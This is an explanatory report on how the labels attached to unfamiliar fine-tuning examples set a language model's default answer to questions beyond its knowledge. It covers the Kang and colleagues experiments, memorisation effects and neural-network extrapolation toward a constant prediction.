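# How fine-tuning labels on unfamiliar examples set what a language model says when it does not know

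## Background: pretraining, fine-tuning and questions outside a model's knowledge

In fine-tuning, developers take a language model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it further on examples of the work they want it to do. Some of those examples usually involve facts the model did not learn earlier. The responses developers attach to such examples (the labels) influence what the model later produces when someone asks about other facts it lacks.

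Suppose two copies of one model are fine-tuned on the same trivia questions. The first is trained on the true answer to every question. The second is trained on the true answer only where the original model could already supply it, and on "I don't know" everywhere else. Both are then asked what kind of work Scott McGrew does, a question that neither saw in training. McGrew is a journalist, but not a famous one. When Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) put this question to a Google model in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, its answers included "film director", "actor" and "musician", and only sometimes "journalist". The first copy will tend to name a profession, worded as confidently as its correct answers. The second will tend to reply "I don't know". Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*,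 trained models in both ways and proposed that the labels on questions a model cannot answer become its default answer to other such questions.

### Training in two stages

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), given the text so far. It produces text one token at a time, adding each token to the end of the text. In pretraining, an optimisation algorithm runs the network over a very large corpus and adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gives higher probability to the tokens that come next in the corpus.

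The quantity that the algorithm lowers is the cross-entropy loss. If the model gave probability p to the correct next token, the loss on that token is −ln p, which is about 0.1 when p is 90%, 0.7 when p is 50% and 4.6 when p is 1%. For a text of M tokens x₁, …, x_M, the loss is the average:

L = −(1/M) Σₜ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Training penalizes a confident wrong prediction far more than a hesitant one. A model that cannot identify the right continuation therefore minimizes its expected penalty by giving each possible continuation a probability proportional to how often it occurs.

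Pretraining teaches a model the facts that its corpus repeats, but leaves gaps elsewhere. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for a simplified setting with arbitrary facts such as birthdays. In that setting, a pretrained model's rate of false answers should be at least roughly the share of those facts that occur exactly once in its training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least roughly a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the corpus contains no errors. It will rarely get a national capital wrong, because the corpus mentions capitals many times.

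A pretrained model continues text, and does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual first remedy. Developers collect prompts with target responses and continue training the model to minimise cross-entropy loss, now on the response tokens. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a factual target trains the model both to state a particular fact and to answer in a particular manner, including how much detail to give and how confidently to put it. If the model did not learn the fact in pretraining, it can still memorise it from the fine-tuning data. Memorising McGrew's profession does not help it answer questions about other obscure people, but the manner of the answer could carry over to them.

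The *marginal distribution* of the labels is how often each label occurs, regardless of the question. If the correct answers to a thousand multiple-choice questions are split evenly among A, B, C and D, the marginal distribution is 25% for each letter. If we keep the same questions but replace every label with "I don't know", the marginal distribution becomes 100% "I don't know".

Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so researchers often fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA freezes the pretrained weights and trains only corrections that are added to some of the weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 correction to it uses a 4,096 by 16 matrix and a 16 by 4,096 matrix, which together hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the original.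 Kang and colleagues used LoRA at rank 16 in all their experiments, so their findings come from models in which fine-tuning changed only these small added matrices.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores rather than target responses. The model generates a response, a reward function scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. For a trivia question, the reward can come from an answer key. A biography of several sentences has no key, and checking each claim against outside sources during training is slow and expensive. Developers therefore often train a *reward model*, which takes a question and a response and outputs a score to use as the reward. A reward model is commonly a fine-tuned language model, so it also has gaps in its knowledge and has to score some claims that it cannot check.

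### Hallucination and unfamiliar questions

In this report, a hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence, which is also how Kalai and colleagues use the word. An earlier preprint of their work, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), opens with an example in which the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

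Researchers also use the term "hallucination" for answers that contradict the user's prompt, such as a wrong count of the letters in a word given in the prompt. Missing facts don't cause these mistakes, so they are a separate topic.

Models still commonly guess, as in the birthday example. *Jais 3* (2026), a technical report on a family of Arabic-centred models, compared models on short factual questions. Most of the other open models and two of the three frontier models guessed nearly every time they did not have the right answer. A model can instead hedge, which means giving any response that claims less, such as abstaining ("I don't know"), expressing doubt, or giving only the details it can support.

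An input can fall outside a model's training in two ways. If someone asks a model fine-tuned on trivia who founded a certain small village, the question looks like those in the fine-tuning data, but the model lacks the fact. A string of random characters, by contrast, resembles nothing in that data. Kang and colleagues associate the village case with answers that sound right but are false, and the random characters with output that makes no sense.

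The paper defines an input as *unfamiliar* when it resembles the fine-tuning examples in style but needs concepts beyond the pretrained model's knowledge. To avoid inputs with an unusual form, the experiments test each model on held-out questions from the same source as its fine-tuning questions. Becker and colleagues similarly study the facts that a target response requires, and leave aside mismatches of style or skill. Other researchers have studied inputs with an unusual form and found that ordinary neural networks, without any pretraining, often move toward one constant prediction.

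### Measuring unfamiliarity

Researchers have no list of the facts in a network's weights, so they test a model's knowledge by asking it questions. A pretrained model given only a question may continue with more questions instead of answering. The usual solution is few-shot prompting, in which the researcher puts a few solved examples before the question and the model continues the pattern. Kang and colleagues define a question's *unfamiliarity score* as a measure of how badly the pretrained model answers it under such a prompt. They use the score to divide the fine-tuning examples into familiar and unfamiliar ones, and to see how a fine-tuned model's responses change as test questions become more unfamiliar. They compute the score differently for their two main datasets.

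MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a collection of multiple-choice exam questions from 57 subjects, each with four options, A to D. The unfamiliarity score here is the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer, or −ln of the probability the pretrained model gives the right letter. Kang and colleagues count a fine-tuning example as unfamiliar if its score is above 0.36, which means the model gives the right letter a probability below about 70%. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the four letters scores 1.39. The threshold is strict enough that a question counts as unfamiliar even if the model puts 60% on the right letter, for a score of 0.51, and would answer correctly by choosing the most probable letter. Because MMLU has no training portion, the researchers fine-tuned on its evaluation questions and tested on its validation questions. They also rebalanced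 the fine-tuning set so that half of it was familiar and half unfamiliar.

TriviaQA consists of trivia questions with short free-form answers, so the researchers cannot compare probabilities across a fixed set of answer letters. Instead, they sample 12 responses from the pretrained model and classify an example as unfamiliar if more than 6 are wrong. The unfamiliar category thus includes questions about which the model has considerable partial knowledge, such as those it answers correctly in 5 of the 12 samples.

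Both scores are graded, and where to cut them is a choice. Gekhman and colleagues cut a similar measure in a different place. They prompted their model with ten different sets of four examples, and for each set recorded the model's most probable answer along with 16 random samples. A fact is Unknown only if none of these answers is right. The remaining facts fall into three grades:

- HighlyKnown: the most probable answer is right under every set of examples.
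- MaybeKnown: the most probable answer is right under some sets but not all.
- WeaklyKnown: the most probable answer is never right, but a random sample sometimes is.

Scott McGrew's profession is classed as WeaklyKnown, not Unknown. Under the TriviaQA rule, however, a question that a model answers correctly in only one of 12 samples is plainly unfamiliar, because the other 11 answers are wrong. Counting WeaklyKnown facts as Unknown would raise the unknown share of the question set that Gekhman and colleagues used from 36% to 53%.

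The share of questions counted as unknown also depends on how answers are marked. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) scores each question by the share of correct answers among five samples, and treats only a score of zero as a lack of knowledge. Llama 3.2-3B, a small model, scored zero on 88% of a set of medical exam questions when answers had to match the reference word for word, and on 67% when another language model judged whether they were correct. The paper acknowledges that failing to produce a fact is not the same as lacking it but, like most work in this area, treats the two as equivalent for fine-tuning.

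Ignorance and false belief look alike on an unfamiliarity score. A model with no idea of the right letter on an MMLU question might score 1.39, while one that puts 99% on a wrong letter scores at least 4.6, and both questions end up in the unfamiliar group. A measure of confidence would separate them. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, take the average log-probability that a model gives to the tokens of its own answer:

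s(q) = (1/m) Σᵢ ln p(tᵢ | q, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here q is the question and t₁, …, t_m are the tokens of the answer. Computing this score doesn't require knowing the right answer, but a confident mistake scores as high as a confident correct answer. Asaria and colleagues rank the training questions by confidence and choose what fraction at the bottom should get the response "I'm not sure".

However researchers define the limit of a model's knowledge, some fine-tuning questions will fall outside it, and so will some of the questions that users ask later. What determines a fine-tuned model's response to a question outside its knowledge? How far can designers choose that response in advance, through the labels and rewards they attach to other unfamiliar questions?

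## Supervised fine-tuning: the labels of unfamiliar examples become the default answer

Kang and colleagues base their hypothesis about default answers on what the model can learn from each example in supervised fine-tuning. If the pretrained model already links a question to its answer, a small change to the weights is enough to make it give that answer. If it has no such link, it has no basis for matching McGrew with "journalist" and some other obscure name with "architect". It can still reduce the loss on these unfamiliar examples by learning how common each response is among them and giving each response that probability, whatever the question.

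The hypothesis is that the model learns this all-purpose guess for the unfamiliar examples during fine-tuning, and that its later responses move closer to that guess when questions are less familiar. Both steps assume that something inside the network separates familiar from unfamiliar questions. Otherwise the model would also apply the guess to questions it could answer.

### The best guess that ignores the question

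Kang and colleagues call the guess P_unf and define it as the single response distribution with the lowest total loss over the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples:

P_unf = argmin_P Σᵢ L(P, sᵢ)

The sum covers only the unfamiliar examples, and sᵢ is the supervision for example i. This is a target response in supervised fine-tuning and a reward function in reinforcement learning, so the same formula gives a different P_unf in each case. P does not depend on the question, so the model must use one distribution for every unfamiliar example.

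Under cross-entropy loss we can work out P_unf exactly. A guess P costs −ln P(y) on an example with label y. If a fraction q(y) of the unfamiliar examples have label y, the average cost is

−Σ q(y) ln P(y) = H(q) + KL(q‖P)

where both the sum and the two terms below run over all labels y.

- H(q) = −Σ q(y) ln q(y) is the entropy of the labels. It does not depend on P.
- KL(q‖P) = Σ q(y) ln(q(y)/P(y)) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far P is from q. It is zero if P equals q and positive otherwise.

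The best guess is therefore P_unf = q, the marginal distribution of the labels on the unfamiliar examples, and its average loss is H(q).

Suppose half of the unfamiliar examples in a set of multiple-choice questions are labeled B and the other half are labeled C. The table compares some fixed guesses.

| Fixed guess | Average loss on the unfamiliar examples |
|---|---|
| 25% on each of A, B, C and D | ln 4 = 1.386 |
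| 90% on B, 10% on C | 1.204 |
| 12.5% on A, 37.5% on B, 37.5% on C, 12.5% on D | 0.981 |
| 50% on B, 50% on C | ln 2 = 0.693 |
| 100% on B | infinite |

The third row is the marginal distribution of the whole dataset if it also contains an equal number of familiar examples with evenly spread labels. A model that applied this distribution to its unfamiliar examples would have a loss of 0.981 on them, which it could still reduce by moving to the half-and-half guess.

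The default answer can also be a mixture of declining and guessing. Suppose 70 of 100 unfamiliar examples have the label "I don't know" and the other 30 each have a different answer. P_unf then puts 70% on "I don't know" and 1% on each answer, for an average loss of 1.63. Putting 99% on "I don't know" and spreading the other 1% evenly over the 30 answers would raise the loss to 2.41, because cross-entropy heavily penalizes near-zero probability on a label that appears in the data.

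How often such a model says "I don't know" depends on how the developer generates its responses. Sampling picks each response as often as its probability indicates, so the model declines 70% of the time. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token. The first token of "I don't know" has a probability of at least 70%, so a model that has fully reached P_unf declines every time. The same would happen with only 10 "I don't know" labels and 90 different answers, provided that fewer than 10 of those answers begin with the same token. A test that uses greedy decoding can therefore show a model declining every time even when its tendency to decline is weak.

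### Changing the labels on unfamiliar exam questions

To test the hypothesis, Kang and colleagues fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model and varied the labels on the unfamiliar examples. The main experiments used the LoRA set-up described earlier and Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta with seven billion weights.

The researchers compared two sets of labels on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. In the uniform set, the labels were spread evenly over A, B, C and D for both familiar and unfamiliar examples. In the B/C set, the familiar examples kept this even spread, but half of the unfamiliar examples were labeled B and half C. The researchers then tested the model trained on each set on held-out questions and plotted the probability of each letter against the unfamiliarity score, separately for questions whose correct answer was A, B, C or D.

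On familiar questions, both models gave the correct letter a higher probability than the others. As the questions became less familiar, the probabilities from the model with uniform labels approached 25% for each letter, and those from the model with B/C labels approached 50% each for B and C. The B/C model showed this pattern even when the correct answer was A or D.

The B/C model provides most of the evidence. Nothing about an unfamiliar question whose answer is A favours B and C, so the model must have learned that preference in fine-tuning, where only the unfamiliar examples contained it. A uniform prediction on hard questions is weaker evidence because it has many possible explanations, and we would expect it from any model that does not know the answer.

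The labels in this test are artificial. According to a figure caption in the first version of the paper, the unfamiliar examples' labels were sampled from a two-letter distribution. If the researchers drew them without regard to the question, about a quarter were correct by chance, and partial knowledge of the subject could not help the model predict them. The model would then have little to learn from these examples except the blind guess, unless it memorised them outright. Ordinary fine-tuning data has true labels, which partial knowledge does help predict.

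### Why placement matters more than quantity

The TriviaQA experiment used three sets of labels. We can name the resulting models after their labels:

- The *true-answer model* had the correct answer on every example.
- The *relabelled model* had the correct answer on familiar examples and "I don't know" on unfamiliar ones.
- The *random-label model* had "I don't know" on a randomly chosen subset of examples and the correct answer on the rest. The number of "I don't know" labels matched that of the relabelled model.

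The true-answer and relabelled models both answered most familiar questions correctly. As questions became less familiar, the true-answer model gave more wrong answers, while the relabelled model said "I don't know" more often.

This comparison doesn't rule out a simpler explanation, that any model trained on the phrase "I don't know" often enough may start to use it when a question is hard. The phrase appeared many times in the relabelled model's training data and never in the true-answer model's. The random-label model tests this explanation because the phrase appeared as often in its training data as in the relabelled model's.

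In a made-up training set of 1,000 questions, 400 are unfamiliar. The relabelled set has "I don't know" as the label for exactly those 400. A random choice of 400 questions would include about 160 unfamiliar and 240 familiar ones.

| Model | "I don't know" among all labels | Among familiar examples | Among unfamiliar examples (predicted default) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Relabelled | 40% | 0% | 100% |
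| Random-label | 40% | 40% | 40% |

If only the total number of "I don't know" labels mattered, the relabelled and random-label models would behave alike. If the labels on the unfamiliar examples determine the behavior, the relabelled model should decline more often as questions become less familiar, and the random-label model should decline at about the same rate however familiar the question is.

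Kang and colleagues report the second pattern, in which the random-label model's predictions did not vary with unfamiliarity. They presumably mean how often it declined to answer, since the answers it did give can hardly have been as accurate on unfamiliar questions as on familiar ones. A model learns to say "I don't know" when it lacks knowledge only if its training data pairs that response with questions it can't answer. If the response is assigned at random, the model learns to decline some share of all questions, including ones it could answer.

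The paper attributes the differences between the models to the unfamiliar examples, as the only factor that varies. They are the only difference within the MMLU pair and between the true-answer and relabelled models. The random-label model also differs in its familiar examples, some of which are now labelled "I don't know", so the flat rate at which it declines to answer reflects both changes. This control rules out an explanation based on quantity, but it does not isolate the effect of the unfamiliar labels as cleanly as the other comparisons do.

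In an appendix, Kang and colleagues repeat the TriviaQA experiment with Mistral 7B, an open model of similar size from another developer, and report the same behaviour. They give the results of these experiments as plots, without a table of values, so we can tell which direction each model moves but cannot quote how close it comes to P_unf or how much the two pretrained models differ.

### From "hedged prediction" to mirrored responses

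The paper's terminology changed between versions. The March 2024 version called the default a "hedged prediction" and used only MMLU for its controlled tests. The May 2024 version added controlled TriviaQA tests, including those with random labels, and described hallucinations as mirroring the responses attached to unfamiliar examples. The published version keeps that description.

"Hedged" describes how the model spreads probability over many answers, as a gambler hedges by spreading money over several outcomes, but it is misleading as a description of what users read. In ordinary fine-tuning, where every label is a true answer, each response drawn from that distribution is a single confident statement, such as that McGrew is an actor. Such a response is not hedged in the sense used in this report, where hedging means claiming less.

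### Why invented answers fit the question

Taken literally, P_unf cannot be the whole default answer, because it does not depend on the question. The labels of a trivia dataset include people, cities, years and films, so a model that drew from their marginal distribution would sometimes answer "Who wrote this novel?" with "1912" or "Lisbon". Fine-tuned models rarely make this mistake. For example, the wrong answers that Gekhman and colleagues collected for McGrew were all professions.

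A model can lack a fact and still understand most of the question. For example, it may not recognise the name "Scott McGrew" but still recognise that the question is about an occupation. To extend the derivation to this case, let g(x) be what the model recognises in question x. The best guess based only on g(x) is the marginal distribution of labels among the unfamiliar examples with the same g(x).

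This guess is always at least as good as P_unf. Suppose there are 100 unfamiliar examples, made up of 50 "who" questions labeled with different names and 50 "where" questions labeled with different places. P_unf ignores the question and assigns 1% to each label, for a loss of ln 100 = 4.61. A guess that uses the question word assigns 2% to each label of the right type, for a loss of ln 50 = 3.91. Training therefore favors using the question word, which a pretrained model can already do.

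The distinction matters a great deal for longer responses, but hardly at all in the multiple-choice experiment, where every question has the same four possible answers. Kang and colleagues acknowledged something close to it in the first version of their paper, where they described the default for long answers as a response structured like the fine-tuning responses, but with details that may not fit the prompt.

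*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) shows a default of this kind in small language models trained from scratch on biographies of invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. A model's loss on these attributes first fell quickly, then stayed level for a long time. The plateau matched the entropy of the attribute values, which is the loss of a model that gives each value a probability equal to its overall frequency, regardless of the person.

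Zucchet and colleagues also examined attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. Early in training, the models gave the person's name little weight compared with the surrounding text, which indicates the type of attribute. In effect, they predicted a typical university after "received their education in", whoever the person was.

*Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) shows in theory that training on lesser-known facts can lead a model to ignore the subject's name and give a generic plausible answer, even if it has stored the right one. In tests with Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, fine-tuning on lesser-known facts reduced later factual accuracy by 5–10%, although every label was true. Fine-tuning on a subset of better-known facts worked at least as well as fine-tuning on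 all the data.

The effect depends on how the unknown facts are spread across question types. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, also invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a major. They taught a pretrained model some of these facts through further pretraining and withheld others, so they knew which facts were new to it. When they fine-tuned the model with one type of fact entirely unknown and the other three known, its accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half.

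Dang and colleagues then varied the share of unknown facts within that type. When they kept the remaining known facts in the training data, accuracy declined slowly at first and dropped sharply only once unknown facts dominated. When they removed the known facts, even a few unknown ones seriously reduced accuracy. The more unknown facts a type contained, the less the model attended to the person's name when answering.

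The argument about P_unf could explain this. If every training question about majors is unfamiliar, the wording alone is enough to identify a question where the name won't help. Unless the model memorises the answers, using the name then doesn't lower its loss. If some of the questions are familiar, ignoring names raises the loss on those questions, so training favours keeping the link between names and facts. On this reading, the model learns a default answer for a group of questions it can distinguish from others, and it can give that answer even when it knows the fact if all the training examples in that group were unfamiliar.

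Fine-tuned models learn particular answers from their labels, as well as the general type of answer. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction from Language Models* (2023), whose title is nearly the same as that of Ghosal and colleagues' paper, documents an effect called Frequency Shock. Fine-tuned models give rare entities too often if these appear in the training set, and common entities too rarely if they don't appear there often enough. We would expect this if a model's guesses were shifting from the frequencies in its pretraining text toward those in its fine-tuning labels.

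### When the model memorises the examples

A blind guess, which ignores the question, is the best response to an unfamiliar example only until the model learns that example's answer. If 1,000 unfamiliar examples have 1,000 different answers, a blind guess has a loss of ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 per example, while memorising the answers would bring the loss close to zero. Training therefore keeps pushing the weights toward memorisation. If all 1,000 examples are labelled "I don't know", the blind guess already has almost no loss, so learning to tell the examples apart would reduce it very little.

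How long the guess lasts thus depends on how quickly a model memorises. Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned models on mixtures of known and unknown facts and found that the models fitted the unknown facts much more slowly. Accuracy on held-out questions was best after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had fitted few of the unknown examples. After 50 passes the model reproduced all its training labels, but in one comparison its held-out accuracy had fallen from 43.0% to 38.8%. Unknown examples did little harm early in training, and the harm grew in proportion to the number the model had fitted.

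When Gekhman and colleagues replaced the labels on the unknown examples with "I don't know", the later decline disappeared, and accuracy was 61.8% at both stopping points. This figure covers only the questions the model answered, so we shouldn't compare it with the 43.0%. We would expect this stability from the arithmetic above, since a shared label leaves no individual answers to memorise.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on 8,000 facts it knew well and 8,000 it did not know. They tested it on other facts that it had known well before fine-tuning. In the first one or two passes through the training data, the model learned the question-and-answer format and answered 93% of these test questions correctly. As it began to memorise the unknown facts, this accuracy fell by about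 15 percentage points. A model fine-tuned on the known facts alone showed no such fall.

Kaplan and colleagues considered three possible causes:

- *Behaviour:* every training example rewards giving an answer, so the model learns to answer regardless of what it knows.
- *Capacity:* the new facts take up limited storage and displace old ones.
- *Interference:* learning a new fact disturbs stored facts whose subjects have similar internal representations.

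To separate them, the researchers taught the model which countries invented places were in. Some places had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. With a million invented places, training on the realistic names reduced accuracy on held-out real places by 39 points, while training on the random identifiers reduced it by at most 4.

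Accuracy fell more when the invented place names were more similar to real city names. Two mixed forms were made by replacing one or two tokens of each invented name with pieces of a random identifier. With 10,000 facts at each level of similarity, accuracy fell by 2.1 points for random identifiers, 3.8 and 7.2 for the mixed forms, and 10.3 for fully name-like places. The number of facts and the kind of label were the same each time, so the differences are hard to explain by behaviour or capacity alone. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that interference is a main cause, but note that the three explanations are not mutually exclusive.

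Although the behavioural explanation resembles that of Kang and colleagues, this experiment does not count against P_unf, because the two groups measured different failures. Kaplan and colleagues define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. Kang and colleagues study what a model says when the pretrained model could not answer the question. Their hypothesis does not imply that a model that learns about Bergadena will start placing Milan in Greece. It concerns unfamiliar places, for which a reasonable prediction is that the model will name some country, whether the place has a name-like label or a random identifier.

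Fine-tuning on unfamiliar examples can cause false answers in two ways, which matter most at different times. Before the model learns the examples, it has to guess at them, and the guess can carry over to other unfamiliar questions. As it memorises the examples, it starts to lose facts it used to know. If a fine-tuned model gives more false answers than before, some may be guesses about facts it never knew, and others may be about facts it has lost. Separating these errors requires testing the model on the same questions before fine-tuning, because overall accuracy combines them.

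Training only some of the weights can keep a model in the earlier stage. When Kaplan and colleagues updated only the attention layers, the model answered 94.6% of its known training questions correctly but 1.0% of the unknown ones, and it kept 93.1% accuracy on the held-out facts. When they updated only the feed-forward layers, which process each token's representation separately, the model learned 94.1% of the unknown facts and its held-out accuracy dropped to 78.2%, about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning.

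The groups disagree about the role of attention in this damage. Dang and colleagues found that the loss of known facts went together with reduced attention to names. Zucchet and colleagues found that attention patterns were very stable during fine-tuning, and reproduced the loss in a toy network without any attention. Kaplan and colleagues' feed-forward result fits better with Zucchet and colleagues' findings. But the measurements do not strictly contradict each other, because training other layers can also change attention patterns by changing the representations that the attention layers receive.

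LoRA alone does not prevent memorisation from doing harm. Kaplan and colleagues tried LoRA at several ranks, and other ways of limiting weight changes, and final accuracy on held-out facts stayed between 78% and 84%. Self-distillation, which penalises a model for departing from its output probabilities at an earlier point in training, preserved 91%. Kang and colleagues used LoRA with a learning rate of 0.00001, one fifth of the rate Kaplan and colleagues used, which would tend to slow memorisation. Their results may not hold for a developer who uses a higher learning rate or trains for longer.

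It is less clear what happens to the default answer after memorisation. Zucchet and colleagues tested their models on people absent from the training data. During the plateau, the models' predictions for these people followed the overall distribution of attribute values, as we would expect from a type-specific version of P_unf. Once the models began to learn facts about individuals, they made confident wrong predictions about unseen people, though they were less confident than they were about people they had seen.

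This counts against the idea that a model always falls back on the marginal distribution of its labels when a question is unfamiliar, but it does not contradict Kang and colleagues' experiments. Zucchet and colleagues trained their models until they knew the people in the data, and by then a spread-out guess still helped on few training examples. If unlearned examples keep the default in place, the default should weaken as the model learns them. The models were also small and trained from scratch, so the result may not apply directly to fine-tuning a large pretrained model.

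### Partly familiar questions

The derivation also assumes that the model knows nothing that would help it with an unfamiliar example. Real questions are often partly familiar, which Kang and colleagues list as a limitation of their work. Their thresholds for unfamiliarity include many such questions, such as MMLU questions on which the pretrained model already favours the correct letter. When such an example has a true label, training does not push the model to replace its partial knowledge with a blind guess.

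The plots show a gradual change from recall to default, but an average can hide differences between questions. Suppose a group of partly familiar questions has an average probability of 62.5% on the correct letter. Every question might be at 62.5%, which would mean the model blends recall with the default. Or half might be at 100% and half at 25%, which would mean it recalls some answers fully and guesses the rest. In the second case, it would be easier to get the model to decline only when it lacks the answer.

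Kaplan and colleagues found some evidence that partial knowledge is fragile. They sorted held-out facts into Gekhman and colleagues' grades of how well a model knows a fact. After ordinary fine-tuning with unknown facts, accuracy fell from about 64% to 43% on MaybeKnown facts, which the model had got right under some prompts but not all. Accuracy on HighlyKnown facts fell by about 13 points. Removing the unknown facts from the training data kept MaybeKnown accuracy near 60%.

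The result was reversed for WeaklyKnown facts, which the model had produced only in occasional random samples. Before fine-tuning, the model got about 15–17% of them right. Ordinary fine-tuning left accuracy at about 14%, but fine-tuning only on well-known facts cut it to 4–5%. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that practice on easily recalled facts may make weakly stored ones harder to reach. Leaving unfamiliar examples out of the training data therefore protects some partly known facts but suppresses others.

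## Neural networks on unusual inputs: predictions move toward one constant

A language model can learn a default answer in fine-tuning because its training data includes unfamiliar questions with labels. Other networks receive out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are of a kind that never appeared in their training data and so have no labels there. For example, a classifier trained on clean photographs may receive noisy ones, and a model trained on skin images from one country may receive images from another.

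Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as inputs become less like the training data, a neural network's predictions often move toward a constant value. This value is close to the best guess the network could make without seeing the input. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* questioned the common belief among researchers that networks are erratic on out-of-distribution inputs and confident in their mistakes. Katie Kang also led the later study of fine-tuning labels.

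### Confidence on unusual inputs

Much of the evidence for the older belief came from image classifiers. A classifier computes a number, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Researchers usually take the largest probability as the network's confidence.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, generated images by repeated mutation, keeping those that a network classified most confidently. After 200 generations, a digit classifier had a median confidence of 99.99% on images that look nothing like digits. Because the images were selected for high confidence, this result doesn't show how a network treats a typical unusual image. A larger classifier, trained on 1.3 million photographs, was harder to fool. When the search mutated pixels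 individually, median confidence was about 22% after 20,000 generations, although a search that produced regular patterns reached 88%.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found overconfidence on ordinary test images too. A 110-layer network's average confidence was well above its accuracy. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, made the strongest claim about OOD inputs, showing that classifiers built from ReLU units almost always become highly confident far enough from the training data. ReLU units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Pixel values have a fixed range, which limits how far a photograph can be from the training data.

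Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, had already found that a digit classifier was usually more confident on real digits than on random noise. Its average confidence on the noise was 91%, which seems to support the older belief. But when one real digit and one noise image are picked at random, the digit gets the higher confidence about 90% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Across all the paper's image tests, this figure ranged from 85% to 99%.

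The results for text varied more. A network trained to label parts of speech in newspaper text was more confident on newspaper text than on tweets in 80% of such comparisons. For blog posts, which are closer in style to newspapers, the figure was only 61%.

Confidence can fall on OOD inputs while overconfidence grows. Suppose a classifier's accuracy drops from 95% to 40% on noisy images and its average confidence drops from 97% to 70%. The gap between confidence and accuracy has grown from 2 points to 30. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that most models become more overconfident as data moves away from the training distribution. Hendrycks and Gimpel's finding that confidence falls therefore doesn't imply that it falls far enough to match accuracy.

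### The optimal constant solution

Kang and colleagues proposed that falling confidence is one case of a more general pattern, which also appears in networks that predict quantities. They call the constant that predictions approach the *optimal constant solution* (OCS) and define it as

f\* = argmin_f (1/N) Σᵢ L(f, yᵢ)

Here y₁, …, y_N are the training labels, L is the loss, and f is a single output that the network must give for every input. The definition resembles that of P_unf, except that the average runs over all the training examples. What the OCS looks like depends on the loss:

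- *Cross-entropy:* the OCS is the marginal distribution of the training labels, by the same argument that gave P_unf. Many sets of logits produce this distribution, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.
- *Squared error:* the loss is (f − y)². The derivative of the average loss is (2/N) Σᵢ (f − yᵢ), which is zero when f is the mean label.
- *Gaussian negative log-likelihood:* the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the loss is ln σ² + (y − μ)²/σ², leaving out constants. The best μ is again the mean label. The average loss is then ln σ² + V/σ², where V is the variance of the labels, and this is lowest at σ² = V.

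For example, if the training set is four photographs of people aged 20, 30, 40 and 70, the OCS under squared error is an age of 40. Under the Gaussian loss, it is a mean of 40 with a standard deviation of 18.7, which gives an average loss of 6.9. Keeping the mean at 40 but predicting a standard deviation of 5 would raise the average loss to 17.2, mostly because the age of 70 would be six standard deviations from the mean.

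Only one of the two constants shows the user that the prediction is uncertain. A standard deviation of 18.7 years means the network can hardly estimate the person's age. The squared-error network outputs only "40", as it might for a clear photograph of a 40-year-old.

Networks also pass through the OCS early in ordinary training. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, trained networks to place items in a hierarchy of categories. At first, the networks gave nearly the same output for every item, close to the average label, and they learned to distinguish the items later. The researchers proved that this happens in simplified linear networks with bias terms (learned numbers added regardless of the input), under certain symmetry conditions on the data. They also observed it in convolutional image networks and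 found signs of it in people who learned a version of the task over three days. The plateau that Zucchet and colleagues observed in small language models was a similar phase.

The OCS and P_unf can be quite different. In the multiple-choice experiment with B/C labels, the OCS gives some probability to all four letters, but the fine-tuned model approached an even split between B and C on unfamiliar questions. It could learn a separate guess for these questions because they made up half of its training examples. A network trained only on clean photographs cannot learn a separate guess for noisy ones, so the constant for the whole training set is the natural candidate for its default.

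### Why shrinking outputs are not enough

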